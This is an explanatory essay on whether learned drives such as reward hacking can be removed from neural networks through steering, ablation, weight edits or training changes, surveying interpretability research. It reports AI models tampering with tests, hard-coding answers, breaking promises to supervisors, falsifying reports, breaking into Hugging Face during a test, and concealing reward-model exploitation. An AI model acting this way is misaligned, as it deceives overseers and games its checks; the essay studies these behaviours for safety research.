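# Removing a specific learned drive from a neural network: what steering, ablation and editing can and cannot do

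## What it would take to remove a drive from a neural network

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn most of what their developers want, but also some things nobody wanted. For instance, a model may learn a tendency to give harmful advice or to pursue a high score by whatever means work. Developers would like to remove such a tendency from the trained network without changing the rest. Whether they can depends on how a network stores what it has learned, what counts as a drive, and how anyone could tell that the removal had worked.

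### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the layer before and passes a number on. The strength of each connection is called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during training, when the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve performance. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, and they vary with the input. Changing the activations therefore affects only one run of the model, while changing the weights affects every later run.

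Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave an account of what happens to that vector next. They call it the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, and the MLP layers between them (short for multilayer perceptron) process each token separately. If $h_0$ is a token's vector at the start and $f_i$ is what layer $i$ adds, the stream after $n$ layers is

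$$h_n = h_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n$$

The residual stream is a vector that can have tens of thousands of entries in large models. It does no processing. Whatever one layer adds to it stays available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

Training usually comes in stages. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes pretraining as teaching a model to predict how a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation, continues. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller datasets. For tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

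Nobody writes a drive into the network at any of these stages. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses a colleague's phrase to describe such systems as "grown more than they are built". He compares them to plants, whose growers control the conditions but not the exact shape.

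*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes how an unwanted drive might grow. It models a network as a collection of computations, each of which makes certain actions more likely in certain contexts. Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to reward, so it selects them by the behaviour they produce. If two different computations would lead to the same rewarded action, the reward does not favour either one, even if they would produce very different behaviour in other contexts.

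### Behaviour, disposition and drive

When a coding assistant is trained to repair faulty programs, it usually receives a program and a description of what is wrong with it, as Gui (2026) describes in *Coding or Cheating?*. Its reward comes from running tests that fail on the faulty program and pass on the correct one. Passing the tests is only a proxy for a working program, as Rogero (2026) also notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, and the assistant can pass them without repairing anything. It can delete or rewrite the failing tests, or it can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls the first trick "test-oracle tampering" and the second "visible-test overfitting". If these tricks earn the reward, training reinforces them just as it would reinforce an honest repair.

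Suppose an assistant has learned to cheat during training. Its behaviour is what it does on a given input. For example, when faced with a hard bug, it deleted a test.

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave a certain way across situations, including ones that have never come up. The standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck, even while it stands untouched in a cupboard. Likewise, the assistant is disposed to cheat if it would cheat whenever an honest repair proved too hard, even if no one has yet given it a task that hard. A log of past cheating is evidence of this disposition, but a log without cheating is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the assistant may not have faced a hard enough task.

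A drive is a disposition that works as a motive, meaning that the model acts in order to bring something about. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's account, on which wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce it if one's beliefs were true. What a model does because of a drive therefore depends on its beliefs, which can simply mean the information it acts on. If an assistant has a drive to pass the tests, changing its information about what counts as passing should change what it does. If we tell it that the scoring program treats a deleted test as a failure, it should stop deleting tests and look for another trick, whereas an assistant that deletes tests merely out of habit would continue.

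*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such a habit with a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about reward. That would be reward hacking (scoring highly in a way the designers did not intend) without reward-seeking (acting because of reasoning about what would be rewarded). But usage of "drive" varies, and the LessWrong post *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* defines drives as "relatively stable dispositions toward certain actions or outcomes", which also covers the skipping habit.

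None of these definitions describes what a drive looks like inside a network. Mallen and Shlegeris say explicitly that when they attribute a motivation to a model, they are summarising its inputs and outputs, not claiming that some part of it corresponds to the motivation. Anyone who hopes to cut a drive out is making the stronger assumption that such a part exists.

The philosophy of dispositions also helps define "cutting out" a drive. According to David Lewis's analysis, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a disposition rests on an inner property of the object, which causes the result when combined with the right trigger. For a glass that breaks when struck, this property is its molecular structure. For the assistant, it would be some pattern in the weights. If the glass is wrapped in packing material, it no longer breaks when struck, but its molecular structure is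 unchanged. Philosophers disagree about whether the wrapped glass is still disposed to break when struck or only disposed to break when struck without its packing. Engineers don't need to settle this, since on either view the glass breaks when struck once the packing is removed. Removing a drive therefore means changing the pattern in the weights that underlies it, while suppressing the drive leaves that pattern in place and blocks its effect.

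### Concepts as directions

A modern network has billions of weights, and the pattern behind a drive might be spread across them in a way that nobody could ever disentangle. The main reason to hope otherwise is that directions in the network's activation space seemed to be better units to study than single neurons. Sharkey and colleagues recount that many neurons responded to several kinds of thing at once, which often made them poor units to study.

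A direction is a unit vector in the space of activations, taken to stand for a concept or trait. The classic example, repeated in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026), comes from the vectors that earlier language models assigned to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "king" from "queen". Adding that difference to "king" therefore gives roughly "queen", as if a single direction stood for gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions. Its strong form, which has known counterexamples, covers every feature a network uses, while its weak form covers only some.

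*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states the hypothesis in a form that shows why surgery looks possible. If the concepts present at some point in the computation have vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the hidden state there is their sum:

$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

What has been added can be subtracted. Let $d$ be the direction for cheating on tests, if there is one. The dot product $h \cdot d$ measures how far the current activations lie along it. A probe, meaning a simple classifier trained on activations, could use that number to detect that cheating is under way. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha d$, with a negative $\alpha$ to push away from cheating. Ablation deletes the component altogether:

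$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

After this step $h' \cdot d = 0$, so the activations at that point in the network no longer vary along $d$. Amodei compares this kind of intervention, turning one concept up or down, to "zapping a precise part of someone's brain".

Ablation can also damage other concepts, because it acts on the whole sum. Every other concept vector $c$ becomes $c - (c \cdot d)\,d$, so it loses whatever part of it lay along $d$. Only concepts at right angles to $d$ are unchanged. If the vector for "this file contains tests" points slightly towards the vector for cheating, ablating the cheating vector also damages the one for tests. Some overlap is unavoidable if concepts outnumber dimensions, because a space with ten thousand dimensions has room for only ten thousand directions at right angles to one another, and Amodei suspects that even a small model holds a billion concepts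 or more. The damage may still be small, since such a space has room for vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles, but it has to be measured for each drive.

### Five tests of a successful removal

Machine unlearning is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or abilities. When the aim is to remove the influence of certain training data, success can in principle be defined clearly. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe the standard, which is that the unlearned model must be statistically indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the data. This comparison is rarely possible for a drive, because no one can list the examples that gave rise to it, so the evidence has to be indirect. Xu and colleagues sort such evidence into six kinds, and experimenters already use similar checks. *Don't Forget Your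 Embeddings* (2026), for example, judges the erasure of knowledge by whether the knowledge is gone, whether neighbouring knowledge survives, whether the model still writes coherently, and how easily it relearns what it lost. For a drive, five tests cover what needs to be checked.

The intervention has to act on *the right target*. This is harder for a drive than for a fact, because nothing in the network marks which direction corresponds to the drive. An engineer who finds a direction that is active whenever the assistant cheats may have found the one for deleting files, difficult tasks or talking about cheating. If the engineer removes the wrong direction, the assistant might stop deleting tests and start writing code that recognises their inputs. It might also cheat as before but stop mentioning it in its written reasoning.

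Removal also has to be complete. Suppose the assistant used to cheat on forty of a hundred hard tasks and now cheats on two. That may be a real improvement, but if rewording the requests brings the number back to forty, the drive was never removed. Xu and colleagues call this behavioural suppression, which means blocking an output whose source may still be recoverable.

Removing the drive should also cause *no other change*. If an assistant stops cheating because it can no longer write working code, the drive has not been removed in any useful sense. Subtler damage is more likely. The assistant might refuse to correct a test that really is wrong, or it might give up early on hard problems because the determination that led it to cheat also led it to keep trying. Checking for such damage requires testing abilities that seem unrelated to cheating as well as those closely related to it.

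The fourth test is *effect in new situations*. Engineers design an intervention from examples, and it can fit those examples instead of the drive. The assistant may behave perfectly on the kind of repair task used to design the intervention, then invent results when asked for a data analysis. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that acts on its estimate of what its grader rewards can look just like a well-behaved one while it is being graded. A convincing test therefore needs tasks unlike those the engineers worked from, including some that give the model no sign that it is being graded.

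Finally, the removal should *persist under further training*, because developers keep updating their models. If the drive returns after a week of fine-tuning on unrelated material, it was probably never fully removed. Its return is harder to interpret when the new training rewards cheating, because that could teach the drive to a model that never had it. In that case, the useful comparison is how quickly each model learns to cheat. If the treated assistant starts cheating again after fifty examples, and a similar assistant with no history of cheating needs five thousand, then part of the old drive remained after the treatment.

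An intervention can do well on some of these tests at the expense of others. Intervening more strongly along a direction may eliminate the remaining cheating but also damage useful abilities. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* describes the same tradeoff in removing knowledge, where traces that a method misses make relearning easier and lead to more aggressive updates, which make the model less useful. Xu and colleagues therefore want experimenters to set thresholds in advance for how much of the target may remain and how much else may change, and to count a removal as successful only if it meets every threshold under every condition tested.

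### Three places to intervene

Developers can act on a drive while the model runs, after training, or during training. This section covers these options in that order, from least to most drastic.

A run-time intervention leaves the weights as they are and uses a separate piece of code to change the activations on every run, by steering or ablation. Both methods need a direction, so someone first has to find where the disposition is represented. These interventions are quick to try and easy to undo, which makes them good experimental tools. If ablating a supposed cheating direction does not reduce cheating, for example, the direction was probably the wrong one, or at least not the only one. But because the weights are unchanged, anyone with a copy of them can run the assistant without the extra code and get the old behaviour back.

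Editing the weights goes further because the change becomes part of the model and is kept in every copy. An engineer can calculate an edit directly, such as one that stops every layer from adding to the stream along the cheating direction, or can fine-tune the model until it stops cheating. Neither method guarantees that the pattern behind the drive is gone. Fine-tuning selects for good behaviour on the examples used, and a model can behave well on those by learning when not to cheat.

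The third option is to change the training process so that the drive never forms, or forms only where developers can access it later. They might write tests that are harder to fool, so that cheating earns no reward. Mallen and Shlegeris also discuss the reverse, changing the instructions during training to match what the reward actually favours. A model that follows its instructions then no longer earns less reward than one that ignores them. These methods do not depend on finding a direction, but someone has to foresee the drive. If a model already has the drive, its developers would have to train it again.

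## Whether a trained network contains a separate drive

To target a drive, steering, ablation and direct weight edits would need a part of the network, such as a direction or a set of weights, that meets two conditions. Changing that part has to change what the model does wherever the drive operates, and it has to leave nearly everything else the model does unchanged. The first condition fails if the network uses different parts to produce the drive in different situations, and the second fails if the same part also supports other useful behavior.

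Observing a network's behaviour cannot settle whether it contains a separate drive. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that mathematically models how reinforcement learning selects motives, points out that a network could in principle memorise a table of good actions for every training task and never represent reward. On those tasks, it would act just like a network that works out what its grader (the program or model that scores its outputs) will score highly. Only the second network contains anything an engineer could call a drive for reward.

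### One action, several motives

Reward hacking concerns what a model does and reward-seeking concerns why it does it, but people often confuse the two. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that either can occur without the other.

Meinke's example of hacking without seeking is an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to spin in circles collecting points. The agent had no concept of a grader, and training had strengthened the moves that scored. Meinke illustrates seeking without hacking with a coding model that sees it could pass the tests by hard-coding the expected answers, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and solves the problem properly. If the model instead concludes that the trick would work, and uses it, it is both seeking and hacking. A model that solves the task as intended without considering the score is doing neither.

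An engineer who sees only the finished code cannot tell whether a model cheated, or stayed honest, out of habit or by calculating how the grader would respond. If a model stayed honest because it expected the grader to penalize cheating, removing its reward-seeking might have no visible effect. Removal might even make the model worse, if it also has a habit of hard-coding expected answers and had been suppressing that habit only because of the grader.

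A model's behavior in new situations can help distinguish the motives. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded this act, so the models must have done it in pursuit of a high score. That is plausible, but a single incident cannot rule out a broad habit, such as searching for any file that mentions scoring.

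### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, designed an experiment to test the distinction. Since a drive acts through a model's beliefs, they define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

To change the models' beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and transcripts, that treated a made-up fact as true. One set claimed that OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks. The researchers chose points of programming style with no right answer, so that a model would have little reason to switch apart from somebody's preference. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would be a poor way to change the beliefs, because a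 capable model may recognise a test and do what it thinks the evaluators hope to see.

Their early attempts taught a model what one party wanted and left the others out, which did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, after reading that a fictional EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law and adopted the style. A model that copies the grader's taste might likewise be trying to serve its users, on the assumption that they want the same thing. So the researchers set the parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style $f$ and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the share of solutions written in style $f$, the measure is

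$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users want } f)$$

The logit of a rate is the logarithm of its odds. Using the logit keeps the measure informative when a model almost always or almost never writes in style $f$ to begin with. A positive $\Delta_f$ means the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please. On three other evaluations, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attributed to weak training.

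They then took four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot, covering three points of style, six pairings of the four parties and both directions, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. Later snapshots sided with the grader more than early ones did, whichever party it conflicted with. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and EU law, the results changed comparatively little, so later snapshots had not just become more responsive to any authority they read about. The researchers also checked whether later snapshots learned the documents better, or remembered them more often because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the trend. The size of the increase varied by task. Of the four evaluations they examined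 most closely, two showed a clear rise and two gave mixed results.

The effect was stronger in tasks that tested honesty. In one, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and finishing the job. When the documents said that the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty, a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it had read any documents. When the preferences were reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late model recalled that the leadership condemns broken commitments, reasoned that its grade usually depends on passing tests, and made a promise it already planned to break. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify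 regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues provide the best behavioural evidence for a drive that reaches across tasks, since changing a model's belief about one party changed both its punctuation and its lying. But they did not look for the mechanism that acts on such beliefs, and many separate habits that depend on the same belief would produce the same result as one central drive. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, because a model's reasoning might focus on graders in tasks that resemble its training and on pleasing the user in ordinary chat.

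The effect varies between models. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that others had trained to reward-hack. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

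### Why varied training favours general motives

The variety of the training tasks may matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It starts from how often a model shows the trait, such as reasoning about its grader. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

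The simpler model in *Physics of RL* shows how such a result can arise. Suppose that on a given task a network reasons about reward with probability $p$, and otherwise relies on a habit specific to the task. Let $s_R$ be its average reward when it reasons about reward and $s_H$ its average reward when it follows the habit. Its overall average is

$$J = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_H$$

Training adjusts the network to increase $J$. If $z$ is the log-odds of $p$, the push on $z$ is

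$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(s_R - s_H)$$

Reward-seeking therefore grows only while it scores better than the habit, and it grows slowly while it is rare, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. The habit also improves with practice. On a single task, it can come to score as well as reward-seeking before reward-seeking is common, and training then no longer increases $p$.

Adding tasks can change the outcome. A habit that works for repairing Python programs may help little with filling in spreadsheets, whereas working out how the grader will score the result could help with both. Training on each task then strengthens reward-seeking on the others. In the post's model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so the number of tasks needed grows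 roughly as a power of how rare reward-seeking was at the start.

All this assumes that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. *Physics of RL* also concedes that some of its simplifications are unrealistic, such as the assumption that practicing the habit never improves the reward-seeking approach. One reader objected that the model ignores the effort of reasoning about the grader, and that if reasoning about reward works only by drawing on the same skills as the habit, the network would do better to put that effort into improving those skills. Another pointed out that reward-seeking is not unique in being general, since arithmetic also carries over between tasks.

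Both models describe how often a pattern of reasoning occurs, but not where it is stored in the network. Transfer does offer a hint about location. If practice on one task strengthens reward-seeking on another, reward-seeking on both tasks must rely on some of the same weights, so a motive that spread this way cannot consist entirely of unconnected habits. But those weights could also be used for planning or for guessing what a user means, in which case the drive would fail the second condition for surgery. Finding out requires looking inside the network, which researchers have so far done most directly with small game-playing agents.

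### Redirecting a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network of 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When Mini's team put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. The team collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to these two places forked. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted which path the network took with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network therefore seemed to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it followed.

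The researchers then looked about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Each grid corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. They picked out by eye eleven channels that were active where the cheese was, then overwrote them with values from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels evidently carried the location of the cheese, along with a little other information that affected the choice.

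When Mini and colleagues set just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to +5.5, the network often ignored the real cheese and walked to the spot that activation stood for. This worked best for spots near the route to the top right corner. The researchers measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the direct path to the target, which made long and short paths comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, and they concluded that the network had other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

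The team also tried to remove the network's drive towards cheese. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, took the difference between the activations, and subtracted that difference at every step. Across a hundred mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Two further results suggest that the subtraction did not remove a drive. Adding the difference did not strengthen the network's pursuit of cheese, and a difference computed in one maze usually had no effect in another unless the cheese was in the same place. The most likely explanation is that the subtraction mostly hid the cheese from the network. An intervention that changes how a network represents its surroundings can thus be mistaken for one that changes its goals if it is tested in only one maze.

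### Looking for a goal that can be swapped

In 2022, John Wentworth proposed a more ambitious approach called "retargeting the search". An advanced agent might contain a general search process that takes a goal as input and finds a way to reach it. If so, engineers could replace the goal and leave the search process alone. This would be ideal for removing a drive, because there would be only one place to overwrite.

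*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find something like a separate drive in a toy agent, a transformer with about five million weights. The researchers trained it for a billion steps in Craftax, a two-dimensional, Minecraft-inspired game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. They expected the game's long chains of subgoals to encourage planning.

The researchers first trained probes on the agent's activations to predict which goal it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but probes given only the game's raw observations did just as well. In Craftax, an agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what it should do next, so an accurate probe is no evidence that the agent represents a goal. Steering with the probes' directions did not make the agent take up other goals.

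Next they tried editing the weights. They fine-tuned copies of the agent on different rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and penalised large changes to the weights. Then they copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to score as well on the new objective as the fine-tuned copy. They used this method to get the agent to hunt cows, craft torches and build bridges across water.

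The researchers favour a more modest interpretation of this result than a goal slot. The transplanted weights seem to strengthen immediate reactions, such as going for coal when there is coal to gather, without any long-term planning. Each set of weights was specific to one goal, and the researchers found no common set that they could direct at any goal. They consider the evidence inconclusive on whether the agent evaluates goals at all.

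The experiment is also weaker evidence about removal than the small number of weights suggests, because a transplant adds a preference. A few hundred weights may be enough to strengthen a behaviour that many thousands of others carry out, and deleting those few hundred might not stop it. One small agent is also weak evidence that networks in general lack a search process. *Searching for Goals* cites studies of another game-playing agent that had learned to plan by searching both forwards and backwards, although its game offered no other goals to search for.

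### A compact part or many habits

These results can be read in two ways. On the first reading, drives are compact, and better tools will find them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* takes roughly this view when it uses "motivations" for high-level features that sit between a model's input and the lower-level features that choose its words. Højmark and colleagues cite some support from a large model: when Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour shifted and its training reward fell. The disappointing results with small agents would then reflect the agents' size and the crudeness of the methods. Researchers picked the cheese channels by eye, and a linear probe can miss a goal that a network represents in some other way.

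On the second reading, "drive" is a name for a pattern across many habits, each tied to its own context. The toy agent fits this reading well, as does the maze network, whose preference for cheese depended on how near the cheese was. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to expect drives in large models to be messy. It argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally, and it expects real models to have blurry versions of these motives rather than clear-cut ones.

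If the drive to please the grader is compact, a direction that engineers find in coding tasks should also affect whether the model keeps its promises, and ablating it should reduce misbehaviour in both settings with little other damage. If the drive is a collection of habits, the ablation should work on tasks similar to the ones where the direction was found, and less well as tasks become less similar. Engineers could find more directions for the remaining cases, but ablating each one would also damage something else. Better tools would reveal more directions to remove, but engineers might never find them all.

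Even a compact drive might return if training continued after its removal. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that when developers suppress one motive for a high-scoring behaviour, the model may keep the behaviour but do it for a worse motive. For example, a model might follow automatic graders' instructions literally but try harder to understand what people mean. If developers removed its general knowledge of graders, the literal obedience might continue, because it still scores well, and spread to its work for people. Puria does not think this is the most likely outcome, but argues that nobody understands models well enough to rule it out.

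The evidence so far fits neither reading perfectly, and a mixture seems more likely. A model like o3 may have one compact representation of what its grader wants and many separate habits that use it. Editing the shared representation could then have a large effect across many tasks, much as hiding the cheese did in the maze. But the edit would only remove information the habits use, and the habits themselves would remain. It would also make the model worse at legitimate tasks that need this representation, such as helping a teacher write a marking scheme.

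## Finding where a disposition is represented

To intervene on a drive, an engineer needs a candidate direction, feature or set of neurons that seems to go with the behaviour. This is true whether the drive is one compact part or many habits that share a representation. Some search methods compare examples sorted in advance. Others first break the activations into parts, and a researcher then decides which part, if any, looks like the drive. All of these methods can find something that merely occurs alongside the drive.

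### Subtracting averages

The simplest search needs two sets of examples, one with the trait and one without. For the cheating coding assistant, these could be solutions that hard-code the expected answers and solutions that really repair the program. The engineer runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h_j^{-}$$

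Here $h_i^{+}$ are the activations on the $n_+$ examples with the trait, and $h_j^{-}$ are those on the $n_-$ examples without it. Dividing this difference in means by its length gives the direction $d$. Anything that varies in the same way in both sets, such as the topic of the program, tends to cancel out, but any difference between the sets stays in $d$, even if it has nothing to do with cheating.

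Cheating solutions are probably shorter than honest ones, because hard-coding an answer takes two lines and a repair may take twenty. Suppose only two numbers in the activations matter, the first measuring cheating and the second brevity. If the honest solutions average (0, 1) and the cheating ones (3, 5), the difference is (3, 4). Normalizing it gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which weights brevity more than cheating. A short honest solution at (0, 5) scores 4.0 along it, while a long cheating one at (3, 1) scores only 2.6. A monitor built on this direction would flag the honest solution first, and steering against it would affect the code's length more than its honesty. Similarly, if the engineer collects the cheating examples by asking a model to play a careless programmer, the direction will include some of that character's breezy tone.

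The usual remedy is to match the sets. If both averaged 3 for brevity, the difference would be (3, 0), with no brevity component. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, by comparing activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested with those on a matched control prompt. But matching removes only the differences that the engineer thought of.

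### Probes

A probe starts from the same labelled activations. Instead of subtracting averages, a training algorithm looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that best separate the two sets, and the probe then estimates the probability that the trait is present:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

High accuracy means that something in the activations separates the sets, but that may again be brevity. The accuracy may also come only from information in the model's input, as with the Craftax probes.

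Even without such a confound, the best direction for detecting a trait can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one number in the activations is the sum of cheating and file length, and another is file length alone. The ideal probe, $w = (1, -1)$, subtracts the second from the first to recover cheating exactly. But adding $w$ to the activations would also lower the second number, so later layers would process the file as though it were shorter. If file length averages the same in both sets, the difference in means points along $(1, 0)$, and adding it leaves the second number unchanged.

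*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses both methods to look for reward hacking. The researchers computed a difference in means from simple synthetic code examples and built probes to detect the resulting signal. They studied three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. They define hacking fairly broadly, to include copying a solution from memory when the model was told to work it out.

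Goodfire says detection works "quite effectively". Raw accuracy would be a weak measure of this, because hacking is so common that a detector that flagged every run could be right up to 96% of the time. Two other results are more informative. The probes caught cases that language models monitoring the written reasoning had missed, and they generalized well beyond their training data.

To check what the signal meant, the researchers found the passages of internet text that activated it most. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described an image-processing program that hid information it would need later in a barely perceptible signal. This is good evidence that the direction is not just a quirk of the code examples. But both passages describe somebody else's cheating. A model needs a concept of cheating to understand them,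 and would need the same concept to avoid cheating. Goodfire writes that the signal "accompanies" reward hacking, and neither the detection results nor the passages show that it causes any. The uses Goodfire proposes, such as pausing a run or finding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, require only a detector.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Labelled examples help only an engineer who already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

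$$h \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m, \quad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $a_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which $a_i$ is largest. An engineer could look through the features that are active while the assistant cheats and pick one that seems to represent the drive.

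A sparse autoencoder's features may not include the drive, because they reconstruct the model's activations only approximately. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model predicts when the reconstruction replaces its activations at a single layer. With the best sparse autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

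A dictionary's features also depend on the text used to train it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model organism that another team had made from Claude Haiku 3.5. It was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models (networks that score a model's answers during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. In earlier work, automated auditors could uncover this motive with a sparse autoencoder trained on the organism's own data, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder, also trained on generic text, had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting a reward model. Ablating the chocolate feature would have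 targeted only one of the 47 biases, not the motive behind them.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed with the results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recall predicting that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. It mostly did not, and results on unlearning were similarly poor. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovery.

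### The dispute over neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers had lost confidence in individual neurons as a unit of analysis. In the image model InceptionV1, one neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic had a human rater score the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable.

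In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had started the OpenAI project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence from InceptionV1, whose last layers looked jumbled because of flaws in its architecture and weak tools for studying it. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. Cammarata also revisited the standard example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. No later neuron uses that combination, so the network was not storing the car there.

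Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. An apparent second job is often an extension of the first. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns against relying on the 90% figure, which depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

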